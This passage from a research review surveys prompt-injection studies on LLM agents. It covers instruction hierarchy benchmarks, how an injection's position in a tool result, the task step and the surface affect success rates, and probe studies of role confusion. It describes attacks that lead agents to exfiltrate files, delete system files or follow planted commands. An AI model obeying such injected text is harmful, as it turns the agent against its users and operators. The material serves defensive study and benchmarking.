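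Changing the label on the added statement changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases when the statement conflicted with the correct action, and in 1.7% when it supported the correct action. For conflicting statements, the rate ranged from 0.8% on Qwen3-4B to 15.0% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The label only partly worked. Models chose wrongly in 6.7% of cases without the added statement, 9.5% with a conflicting statement marked untrusted, and 12.2% with the same statement marked trusted, so marking it untrusted removed about half of the extra errors. When Liao and colleagues removed the policy about sources, errors with the untrusted statement rose from 9.5% to 14.9%. Most of that increase came from one model, Mistral Small 3.2, whose error rate rose from 2.7% to 20.8%.

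These effects are not directly comparable with the larger ones in WhoWins because the tasks differ. The options in WhoWins are equally reasonable by design, whereas Liao and colleagues gave the agent trusted evidence for one correct action. That evidence gave the agent a reason to resist the added statement, whatever its label. The label was also only text in the prompt, so the experiment did not test whether models keep track of which tool or message a statement came from.

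Incidental differences between two texts can also act as labels. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) found that models followed the higher-ranked instruction about 3 points more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages. This held for 12 of 13 models. An experiment on position therefore has to keep both the language and the meaning of the planted line fixed.

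### Closed models and planted instructions

WhoWins has no attacker. Its tool result contains a plain rule from a configuration file, which a reasonable assistant might well follow. The win rates therefore measure which rule a model follows when plausible rules conflict, and not how often an attack would succeed against a deployed agent. All the text is in English, and all the models have open weights.

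In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations, 19 of them closed, on 2,688 scenarios. In some, the user's request conflicted with a rule in the system message. In others, a tool result contained an unauthorised instruction while the user asked for something ordinary, like a summary of recent emails. On average, models upheld the system's rule against the user in 84.6% of cases and resisted the instruction in the tool result in 69.6%. Closed models averaged 88.7% and 79.3%, and open models 78.6% and 55.5%.

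Models that performed well against users did not always perform well against tools. Grok 4.20 upheld the system's rule against users in 92.7% of cases but resisted the tool result in only 61.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 did better against tools (100%) than against users (93.1%).

The gap between the two averages does not measure the effect of role, because the two sets of scenarios test partly different rules with different wording. The lower-ranked instruction also normally comes after the higher-ranked one in both sets, so a recency effect could lower both scores without changing the gap.

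In the tool scenarios, the researchers varied how they presented the planted instruction. Models resisted 75.4% of instructions that were simply added after the tool's ordinary content. Adding formatting that imitated a boundary lowered resistance to 69.6%, although the instruction stayed inside the tool result and kept the same role. This fits the WhoWins finding that boundaries affect which line a model follows. A version that also acknowledged the tool's content and asked the model to pause its original task lowered resistance to 64.0%.

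Telling models not to trust tool results helped some far more than others. A detailed warning in the system message raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20's resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%.

Resistance also depended heavily on what the instruction asked for. Models resisted 94.0% of instructions to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.9% of instructions to change the language of the reply, like the planted line in the library example. The format tasks in WhoWins resemble the language instructions, so their results may overstate how readily a model would follow a late instruction to do something harmful.

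## The start, middle and end of a tool result

The WhoWins experiments moved whole instructions between messages. Attackers can rarely do that, because the program around the model decides which message a tool result goes into. But someone who can edit a web page or a shared file can often choose where in the text to put an instruction. Researchers have compared these positions since 2023, and the end of the text usually works best. Its advantage over the start ranges from less than half a percentage point to almost twelve points.

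### Early tests

*Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) tested eight chat models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each model received a question followed by a passage of search results and had to answer from the passage; none acted as an agent. The researchers inserted a second, harmless question into the passage, which also contained its answer. The system prompt told the models to ignore any instructions in the passage.

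They measured the damage as the share of a model's normal accuracy that the injection removed. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly with clean passages and 60% with injected ones has lost 25% of its normal accuracy, since (80 − 60)/80 = 25%.

For five of the models, the loss grew as the inserted question moved from the start of the passage to the middle and then to the end. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B resisted injections best and depended less on position, but still did clearly worse when the question came at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the weaker models focus on the last part of the prompt and simply continue the text. Three people read the replies to 100 test cases and found that Claude 2 and Zephyr-7B tended to answer both the inserted question and the user's.

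Debenedetti and colleagues extended the comparison to agents in 2024. They plotted the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o against how far into a tool result the injection ended. Injections near the end succeeded most often, up to 70% of the time on average, compared with 47.7% across all cases.

This comparison did not isolate the effect of position. AgentDojo has fixed slots for injections in its emails, web pages and other data, so a different position usually also means a different task, surface and attacker's goal. Those factors greatly affect the success rate. Attacks in the simulated Slack workspace succeeded 92% of the time, while one goal in the travel tasks was never achieved. A single case can also contain several copies of the injection, because the attack code fills every slot in the results that the task requires.

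The ratio partly reflects how much of the result the attacker wrote. A 90-token injection at the top of a 150-token result has a ratio of 90/150 = 0.6, but the same injection at the top of an 1,800-token result has a ratio of 0.05. A high ratio can therefore mean that the injection fills most of the result, which might help the attack succeed for reasons unrelated to position. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that attacks on the Slack tasks succeed so often because attackers control a large share of what the tools return.

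### Earlier and later fields

*ToolHazard*, from August 2026, varied position more deliberately. It used language models to build 28 simulated environments, such as a hospital billing system and a railway booking service, with 512 tools and 87 tasks that take about 16 steps on average. An attack program looks for free-text fields, such as comments, that one tool can write and another can read. It keeps only the fields that an agent reads while doing the task without an attack, and adds the injection after the field's existing text. Code checks the final state of the environment to see whether the attack worked.

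A tool response can contain several such fields. The researchers put the injection in the last field, in the next candidate, or in one chosen at random, using the same style of attack each time. Injections in later fields succeeded more often.

They chose injections that name the tool the agent should call and supply the arguments, because these succeed often enough to show a difference between fields. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5 followed such injections 59.1% of the time, but followed a plain order to ignore its previous instructions only 1.2% of the time.

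A field's position in a response is related to its content, though. If a medical record ends with a notes field, an instruction there may look more natural than one in the patient's address field. Moving an injection from an earlier field to the last one can therefore change the kind of field it appears in as well as its position.

### The trust region study

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues published a test that comes closer to holding everything else fixed. They built three testbeds with ten tasks each. In the coding testbed, agents repair and write programs. Each task in the tool-use testbed combines six to eight AgentDojo tasks into one longer request, and the workflow testbed has office tasks that require several applications. The researchers made the tasks long so that an agent would naturally read many kinds of text while working.

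The testbeds have 36 surfaces. Nineteen are files in the coding testbed, and 13 are places in the tool-use testbed, such as a hotel review or the memo line of a bank transfer. The workflow testbed has four: a GitHub comment, a Slack message, a Confluence wiki page and a Jira ticket. The researchers tried 24 attack goals, always in the same template, and put each injection at the start, middle or end of the surface's ordinary text. Scripts checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. The rates below count only runs in which the agent read the injection.

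| Testbed | Model | Start | Middle | End | End minus start, in points | Odds ratio, end to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% | 11.7 | 1.61 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| Workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 3.4 | 2.57 |

The last column compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which is a fairer way to compare testbeds with very different overall success rates. By this measure, putting the injection at the end helped the attack most in the workflow testbed, even though it raised the success rate there by only 3.4 points.

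Guo and colleagues describe injections at the end as "consistently more effective". They give confidence intervals for several other comparisons but not for this one, and they do not state the number of runs at each position. The design allows a rough check:

- In the tool-use testbed, about 140 runs per position would be enough to distinguish 39.5% from 51.2% at the usual 95% level. The researchers paired 10 tasks with 12 goals and tried several surfaces in each task, so they probably had more runs than that. The difference is unlikely to be chance, although runs that share a task are not fully independent.
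- In the workflow testbed, 10 tasks, 5 goals and 4 surfaces make 200 combinations. If each ran once at each position, the injection succeeded about 5 times at the start and 11 times at the end. A gap that small could well be chance.
- In the coding testbed, the researchers do give an interval for a comparable group of ten tasks, with all positions pooled. It runs from 10.5% to 14.1%, which covers the rates at all three positions. There is no sign of a position effect.

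The clearest evidence for the end of a tool result therefore comes from one testbed and from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024.

### What the pattern in tool use could mean

The success rate of injections against GPT-4o barely changed between the start and the middle of the tool result, then rose by 11.1 points at the end. If an injection's influence declined steadily with distance from the model's decision, the two changes should have been more alike. The pattern fits better with a preference for only the last hundred tokens or so, which sliding-window layers can create. It also fits the simpler possibility that an injection works better at the end because no ordinary text follows it to draw the model back to its task. A habit of answering the latest message cannot explain the rise, because it would produce the same success rate throughout a message.

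Distance is hard to judge here because the end of a surface may not be the end of the tool result. An email body can be one item in a list of emails, so several more messages may follow an injection at the end of the body. A surface can also be very short, such as the memo line of a bank transfer, where only a few words might separate the start from the end.

If distance from the end matters much, injections at the start or in the middle of a file should succeed less often in longer files, where they are farther from the end. Across 15 files in the coding testbed, Guo and colleagues found only a weak association in that direction (a rank correlation of −0.34), which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

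### How surface and goal compare

The surface mattered much more than the position within it. The next table gives GPT-5.4's conditional success rates for six of the seven goals in the coding testbed. It also includes a tool description, which the researchers tested separately from the 36 surfaces as a reference point.

| Attacker's goal | Tool description | README | TODO | Code file | Data file |
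|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every file and save the list | 100% | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Write an insecure database query | 97% | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% |
| Copy the system's account file | 100% | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Write a biased selection program | 100% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Turn a common command into a destructive one | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Delete the system's account file | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

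The seventh goal, following instructions from an outside website, failed on all four surfaces. Averaged over the seven goals, the injection succeeded 26% of the time in the README and 10% in a data file. That 16-point gap is more than eight times the largest difference between positions in the same testbed.

The attacker's goal matters even more. Injections in the README that used the same template succeeded anywhere from 0% to 86% of the time, depending on the goal. The best place for an injection also depends on the goal. The request for a biased program never succeeded in the README but succeeded 10% of the time in code files.

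Part of the README's advantage may come from the user's own request. In every coding task, the user first asks the agent to look around the project and skim relevant files, including any documentation. An agent could reasonably take this to mean that the documentation should guide its work.

Tool descriptions are the most revealing test of the recency theory because they usually come near the start of the context, thousands of tokens before the decision. The planted instruction still succeeded 97 to 100% of the time for five of the goals when it was in a tool description, far more often than in any file the agent read later. The developer normally writes the tool descriptions, so the model has good reason to trust them, and that trust outweighed any disadvantage of coming early.

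The surface that held the injection, such as a web page or an email, also mattered for GPT-4o in the tool-use testbed. Injections in web pages and reviews succeeded 55 to 64% of the time, depending on the type of goal, and those in emails succeeded 19 to 36% of the time. Guo and colleagues then kept the injection at the end but moved it from a random surface to the kind that had worked best in earlier runs. The success rate rose from 25.6% to 34.7% on goals the earlier runs had not included, and from 38.8% to 77.1% on new tasks.

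The way an injection is presented can have an effect of similar size. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang et al., 2025) measured how often text planted in copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon got agents to click through to an attacker's page. Buttons worked more than three times as often as hyperlinks. Mentioning the user's task in the injection raised its success rate by up to nearly six times.

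### Differences between models, and rates near zero

Guo and colleagues ran the same injections against eight models. GPT-4o took part only in the tool-use tests.

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
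| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 43.6% |

In the coding testbed, the models' rates range from zero to 67%, a spread far larger than any effect of position. The agent software may account for some of this spread, because in the coding and workflow testbeds the Claude models ran in Anthropic's software and the others in OpenAI's. But in the tool-use testbed, where all eight models used the same software, the rates still ranged from zero to 43.6%.

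An effect of position is hard to detect when injections almost never succeed. If moving an injection to the end multiplied GPT-5.4's odds of following it by 1.61, as it did for GPT-4o in the tool-use testbed, the success rate would rise only from 0.3% to about 0.5%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 9,000 runs at each position. Claude Opus 5 never followed an injection at any position in that testbed, so its results can't be used to tell whether a stronger attack would succeed more often at the end.

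Guo and colleagues trained a small language model to write injections against GPT-4o, then tested them on GPT-5.4 without further training. The injections succeeded in 10 of 30 tests, while three standard attack templates failed every time, even in the same places. The successful text imitated the start of a new user message, so the false message boundary may have helped as well as the wording. A model that almost never follows one attack template may therefore still follow other injections.

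The effect of position might also depend on how resistant the model is. In the tool-use testbed, GPT-5.4 explicitly rejected the injection in 33.2% of failed attacks, compared with 0.7% for GPT-4o. If an injection is more noticeable when it appears late, placing it there could help an attack on GPT-4o but make GPT-5.4 more likely to reject the injection.

Gemini 3.1 Pro would be a better model for testing position because its rates of 65 to 67% in two testbeds leave room to rise or fall, but Guo and colleagues reported rates by position only for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

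### Most benchmark attacks come at the end

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, tested 19 models on 40 computing tasks, with 56 attacks hidden in files, settings and program output. In 26,220 attacked runs without a defense, agents followed the injection 19.6% of the time on average across models. The benchmark's software can place an injection before, after or partway through the original text, or replace the text with it.

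However, 50 of the 56 attacks add the injection at the end. Five put it at the start, one replaces the text, and none inserts it partway through. Nguyen and colleagues do not report success rates for each method. Such rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because each attack has its own goal and uses only one method, so a difference in success could come from the goals alone. One attack at the start is meant to make the agent create an administrator account, while one at the end is meant to make it lower a version number.

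The scores from *INFUSE* therefore mostly describe injections at the end of a text. Li and colleagues also put injections at the end in their main tests, because they had found that models were worst at resisting them there. If that position helps attackers, such benchmarks overstate the danger from injections whose position the attacker cannot control. For instance, someone who leaves a comment under an article cannot stop other readers from adding comments below it.

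*INFUSE* also suggests that an attack's success can depend a lot on the software around the model. Its main tests used a simple agent that runs one shell command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded there and repeated them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the same model and task. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on any repeat, but the drop seems too large for that to be the only cause.

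### Why the first line does not win here

In WhoWins, Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting lines in the same message, and models usually followed the first. If models favour early lines within a message, injections should do best at the start of a tool result, which seems to conflict with an advantage for the end.

WhoWins swaps the order of the two lines, but moving an injection within a tool result leaves it after the user's request and the operator policy, which are in earlier messages.

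In the library example, the planted request for French comes after the operator's rule about English whether the request is at the top or bottom of the April newsletter. The first-line advantage could matter if the newsletter also contained a line asking for German. The WhoWins results suggest the model would tend to follow whichever request came first, so an attacker who expected a competing request might prefer the top of the page. None of these placement tests included two conflicting instructions in one tool result.

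The separation between messages does not explain everything, because Li and colleagues put the user's question and the search results in a single message. In their main tests, the user's question always came first, so moving the inserted question did not change which question came first. They also tested the reverse order, with the search results first and the user's question last. If models generally preferred the first instruction in a message, this order should have made the injection stronger. Instead, the models generally resisted it better, except for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

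Several differences could explain this. The models were from 2023, and tags separated the passage from the question. The two questions were also much farther apart than the lines in WhoWins. A preference for the first of two short, adjacent rules may not extend to a question and an instruction buried in a document.

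## Early and late steps of a task

An attacker who can edit a web page or a calendar entry usually cannot control when the agent reads it. The agent might open it first or after a dozen other sources. The injection is in the newest message when the agent first reads the page or entry, at whatever step that happens.

Suppose the library's user had asked for a year of newsletters, each 2,000 tokens long, and one of them contained a planted line 385 tokens before its end. Right after the agent reads that newsletter, the planted line is 390 tokens from the decision, whichever month it is. The task line is 2,035 tokens away after the first newsletter and 24,365 tokens away after the twelfth. If models favour text closer to the decision, injections should succeed more often at later steps, because the planted line's advantage over the task line grows, whereas the step should make no difference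 if models simply answer the newest message.

Most experiments have found that later injections do worse, or about the same.

### From 60% to zero

Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks, such as finding a financial report and summarizing it. Each task had a planned sequence of three tool calls, and the agent could take up to five steps. For each task, Rashidi used one injection, which in separate runs arrived with the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth call.

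| Tool call with the injection | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | Chance of reading | Conditional success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 | 90% | 67% | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 35% | 57% | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 35% | 29% | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. If agents that reached the third call had followed the injection as often as those at the first, the attack success rate there would have been 0.35 × 0.67, or about 23%. About 37 points of the 50-point fall between the first and third calls therefore come from fewer agents reaching the injection, and the other 13 from agents following it less often when they did reach it.

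Agents that missed the injection had usually finished the task before reaching it. In one task, the user asked what meetings were scheduled for the week. The plan was to read the calendar, then the contacts, then some notes, but the agent answered after reading the calendar, so an injection in the contacts never entered its context. The fourth and fifth calls were outside the plan, so only agents that made extra calls saw an injection placed there. Raising the limit from five steps to seven barely changed the pattern.

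The remaining decline among agents that reached the injection, from 67% (12 of 18) to 29% (2 of 7), is based on very few runs. If the step made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. One of the two successes at the third call also came from an agent that had used the tools out of order and reached the injection early. Pooling every call after the first gives 6 successes in 19, a borderline significant difference from the first call (p ≈ 0.05), but the runs are not independent because the same 20 tasks recur at every step.

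The counts of agents that reached the injection are estimates. Rashidi inferred them from the number of calls each agent made and did not check whether the planted text was in its context. In five combinations of task and step, a programming error prevented the tool from delivering the injection.

### Different steps, different tools

Changing the step in this experiment also changed the tool and the surface. In five tasks, the plan was to search for a file and then read it. In the three that tested whether the agent would send data to an attacker, the injection succeeded once when it came with the search results and all three times when it came with the file's contents, one step later. In the two that tested whether the agent would delete something it shouldn't, the injection succeeded both times with the search results and never with the file's contents. Five tasks are weak evidence, but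 they suggest that the effect of a later step depends on the task, and that injections aren't reliably less successful at a later step.

This matters for Rashidi's proposal to clean only the first tool result, which would have covered 12 of the 18 successes. Rashidi acknowledges that an attacker who expected an agent to read files could put the injection in the second result.

Agents that reached later injections followed them less often. Rashidi suggests that harmless results from earlier calls establish what the task is about, which makes a stray instruction look irrelevant. Another possibility is that longer tasks commit the model more firmly to its goal. Rashidi also lists recency, arguing that a deeper injection is farther from the model's response. But in the ordinary loop, the newest result comes right before the model's response at every step, so recency should, if anything, make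 later injections stronger.

A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never followed an injection at any step. When the injection was set to appear in the first call's output, the model answered without calling any tool in 9 of 20 runs and ignored the injection in the other 11. Because the injection's success rate was zero at every step, we can't tell from these results whether the step matters.

### An early start in longer tasks

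*ToolHazard* avoids much of the problem of unread injections. Its tasks are about five times as long as Rashidi's, and it plants injections only where the agent normally reads. To test timing, the researchers put injections built from the same attack template at the earliest such place, the second earliest, or one chosen at random. Attacks succeeded most often at the earliest place.

The surface could again explain part of this, because the earliest readable field and a random one usually belong to different tools. The benchmark's attack program prioritizes places that the agent reads early, so the success rates in its main tests come mostly from early injections.

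Both studies count an attack as successful if the agent carries it out at any point before the run ends. An injection that the agent reads at step 2 of 16 stays in the context for every later decision, unless the program shortens the history. An injection that arrives at the last step can affect only one decision.

This difference can be large. If an agent that has read an injection has a probability h of following it at each decision, and n decisions remain, then:

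chance of following it at some point = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With h at 5%, an injection with 12 decisions ahead of it succeeds 46% of the time, and one with a single decision ahead of it succeeds 5% of the time. If the model strongly favours recent text, so that h halves with each further decision, the early injection still succeeds about 10% of the time, twice as often as the late one. Early injections can therefore have an advantage even if there is a recency effect at each decision. Real agents' decisions are probably not independent, and an agent that has ignored an instruction once may keep ignoring it, which would shrink that advantage.

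An experiment could separate an injection's immediate effect from its chances of succeeding later by restarting the agent at the step when it first reads the injection. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) uses a suitable method in AgentDojo. It replays a recorded run up to the first step at which the injection is in the context, checks that the rebuilt prompt is identical to the original, and then lets the agent continue several times. The branches differ only in what the model generates after that point. Because the paper counts compliance at any later point in the run as a success, a test of recency would need to record how many steps after reading the injection each branch first acted on it.

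### Changing only the order of reading

Guo and colleagues separated the effect of the step from the effect of the surface more cleanly than Rashidi or ToolHazard did. They took one office task in which the agent reads a GitHub comment, a Slack message, a Confluence page and a Jira ticket, and rewrote the request to produce all 24 possible reading orders, so each surface came first, second, third and fourth equally often. They tested five attack goals at three positions within each surface, for a total of 1,440 runs of GPT-5.4.

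| Injected surface comes | Conditional success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | 4.4–10.4% |
| Second | 3.5% | 1.9–6.2% |
| Third | 5.4% | 3.4–8.7% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 3.0–7.9% |

The rates neither rise nor fall steadily, and all four intervals overlap. The surface seemed to matter somewhat more, with rates from 1.4% for Jira to 6.9% for Slack, although those two intervals also overlap slightly.

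This is good evidence against a large effect of reading order in this task, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The intervals imply a little under 300 runs at each place in the order, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than about four points. A four-point increase would nearly double the typical success rate of 5%. The agent also read only four sources, so the task line was never very far back in its context, and an injection in the first source had only a few more chances to work than one in the last.

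### Longer tasks and longer inboxes

Guo and colleagues found that injections succeeded less often in longer tasks in their coding testbed. The success rate was 23.8% in tasks with a single assignment, 12.2% in tasks that combined two or three, and 10.7% in tasks that combined four or five. The interval for the single-assignment tasks is far from those for the two longer groups, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If extra decisions gave an injection many more chances, the success rate should have risen with task length.

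The result fits Rashidi's suggestion that legitimate work makes an injection easier to ignore, but it also has simpler explanations. A request with five assignments contains more explicit instructions that compete with the planted one, and the three groups contain different tasks. The researchers did not vary when the agent read the injection, so the comparison shows that short tasks were riskier in this testbed, but not whether early steps of a long task are riskier than late ones.

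Results are mixed for agents that operate a computer from screenshots. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared injections visible in the agent's first screenshot, such as the first email in an inbox, with injections that appeared in a later screenshot, such as the last email. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections and Sonnet 3.7 to early ones, and both models followed many injections in either condition.

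The difference between the two models may be due to chance. The benchmark has only 13 Messenger cases and 26 email cases for this kind of agent, and results varied between runs. On email, Sonnet 3.7 attempted the attacker's task in 38.5% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points over three runs. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their behaviour may not carry over to current ones.

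The user's request made a much bigger difference than timing. Cao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. An agent writing replies is already sending messages, so a planted request to send one more looks like part of the job. Moving an injection to a later step can easily change how well it fits the agent's current work, and researchers may then mistake the result for an effect of timing.

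### Instructions that come before the first step

Tool descriptions are in the context before the agent makes its first call, earlier than any tool result. Yet in coding tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in tool descriptions far more often than instructions in files it read later.

The researchers also added the instruction to the end of the user's request. Averaged over the seven attack goals, the instruction succeeded about 75% of the time there and about 80% of the time in the tool description. Both places come before any tool results, and both normally contain text from people the model is supposed to obey.

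Other models behave very differently from GPT-5.4. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put the same planted text either in a tool's description or in the result the tool returned. They tested 13 models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. On average, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through tool results and 31.5% through tool descriptions, but the gap was large for some models, and its direction varied. The table gives rates for eight of the models, averaged over the four sets of tasks.

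| Model | Injection in the tool result | Injection in the tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 27% |
| Mistral Large | 62% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 75% |

Nine of the 13 models were more vulnerable on average to injections in the tool result, and four to injections in the description. On the Slack tasks, GPT-4.1 followed 96% of injections in tool results and 4% of those in descriptions, while Gemini 3 Flash followed 20% and 98%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that looked safer when the injection was in a tool result looked less safe when it was in a description. GPT-5.4 would rank as the safest of the 13 on a benchmark that tests only tool results, where no attack on it succeeded, but the same text succeeded in 18 to 41% of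 attempts, depending on the set of tasks, when it was in a description.

### What this does to a simple recency account

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had opposite outcomes even though the injected text was in the same positions for both, so the difference must come from how each model treats tool descriptions and tool results. If recency alone decided the outcome, every model would have been more vulnerable to the tool result. Recency may still raise the success rate of injections in tool results, but the experiment can't show by how much, because moving the text from a description to a result also changed its role and surface.

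Two features of the design probably favoured injections in tool descriptions over those in tool results. An agent always has the description in its context but sees the result only if it calls the tool, and Sakib and colleagues also count runs in which it doesn't. The planted text also presented the attacker's goal as something to do before using the tool, which makes less sense in a result that arrives after the call. Neither feature explains why GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the text much more often when it was in the tool result.

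The more dangerous place was fairly consistent within a model. When Sakib and colleagues used three sets of tasks to predict it for the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time. The model's family was less helpful for prediction, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 are both from OpenAI but have opposite weaknesses. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained the newer model to distrust tool results and gave less attention to descriptions, although the experiment did not test this.

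Whether a model is more vulnerable to injections in descriptions or in results can also depend on the test. In a small replication outside AgentDojo, with 160 runs, Gemini 3 Flash followed every injection in a description and none in a result, and GPT-4.1 was again more vulnerable to results. But Llama 3.3 70B became more vulnerable to descriptions, following 75% of the injections there and 25% of those in results. The main experiment also used only one attack template, and the attacker's goal caused more variation between models than the injection's location did.

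Sakib and colleagues also tested a defence that repeats the user's request after each tool result. On banking tasks with three models, it lowered the success rate of injections in tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%, as a recency effect would predict. Injections in descriptions come before the user's request even without the defence, and their success rate was 51.1% without it and 54.6% with it.

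## What happens inside the model

Researchers have measured and edited the vectors a model computes as it processes text. This work tests whether recent text has a stronger influence on the model's computation, or whether the model processes an injected instruction as if the user had written it. Experiments that change the instruction's position can't show which is happening.

### Probes and patches

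A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the vector at one token in one layer. To build a probe for roles, researchers collect vectors from text whose role they know and fit a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, for each role. For a new vector h, each role gets the score w · h + b, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An accurate probe shows that the vectors contain information about the role, but not that the model uses it.

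A probe trained to detect injections can also learn other features of the conversation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes that read the vector at the last token before the agent's reply, which reflects the whole conversation. Training them with closely matched harmless cases greatly reduced false alarms, but the probes then missed more attacks in new applications.

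In activation patching, a researcher changes a vector inside the model and observes what happens to the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one vector with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts from Rome to Paris, replacing that vector was enough to change the answer. In a variant called steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the vector instead of copying one from another run.

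Patching gives better evidence about cause than probing does, but a copied vector carries everything that differs between the two runs, not just the property being studied. A strong effect at the last position is also not evidence of a recency effect, because the model computes its next token from the vector there. Replacing that vector in the final layer changes the output regardless of which text influences the model more.

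### Tool text that registers as the user's

For *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell trained role probes on ordinary web text. They made five versions of each of 250 passages, each wrapped in the tags of a different role: system, user, assistant, tool, or the model's own reasoning. The words were the same in every version, so the probes could learn only how the tags change the vectors. They also added filler text where needed so that a passage's distance from the start would not reveal its role. They call the probability that a probe gives to the user role "Userness".

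They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in four open-weight models. The style of the text affected the results far more than the tag did. With the correct tags, users' messages averaged 84 to 100% Userness. When the researchers put the entire conversation inside tool tags, the same messages still averaged 76 to 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%.

Results from chat messages may overstate the problem for an ordinary injection. In 100 attacks where an agent fetched a web page containing a hidden command, the command's average scores were 51% for Userness and 33% for the tool role.

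The researchers also tested whether this reading predicts an attack's success. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-20b to summarize web pages that contained a command to send out a private file. The command's wording never changed, but the text around it came in 212 versions. Some claimed that the command came from the user or a tool, some imitated chat formats, and some made no claim. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

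Userness predicted success even after Ye and colleagues controlled for the source stated in the surrounding text. Their regression coefficient is about 6, so a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

The correlation is strong, but the researchers varied the text rather than changing Userness directly. The text around a command could also make it stand out or imitate a message boundary, which might raise Userness and the attack's success rate separately. Another of their experiments has the same limitation. It used attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, and rewriting them in a plainer style, with the argument unchanged, cut their success rate from 61% to 10%.

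Newer models also misread where text comes from. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Role probes found text that the models did not register as tool output in every tool output with an injection and in none of the clean ones. Asking the models where the text came from gave the same result until the researchers planted a line about how to answer that question. Gemma's answers then missed every injection and Qwen's missed 75%, while the probes still caught them all. Asking a model where text came from is therefore a poor substitute for using a probe.

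### Position as a cue to role

In an appendix to the role confusion paper, Ye and colleagues tested how position affects whether a model registers text as system text. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the standard system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, correctly tagged, at token 100. Ordinary chat text at the start registered as system text with a probability near 100%. The probability fell almost steadily after that, and the real system prompt reached only about 5%. In this model, the only one in this test, position affected whether text registered as system text more than the tag did.

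This effect gives extra authority to early text, which fits poorly with a recency account. An injection near the end should look less like a system message and so have less influence. A late position could still help an injection if later text registered more strongly as the *user's*, but the researchers don't report how Userness changes with position.

The WhoWins results don't fully fit either. On both gpt-oss models, the operator policy won more conflicts when it came after the competing instruction. If the policy had lost authority by coming later, it should have won fewer. The policy there was a developer message in a short prompt, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but registering as system text can't be the only factor that decides which instruction wins.

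Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system and user messages conflicted, and compared how strongly the text registered as each role. Using the ratio to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction over the system's gave an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone. AUROC is the chance that a case with one outcome scores higher than a case with the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

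### Where an edit stops an attack

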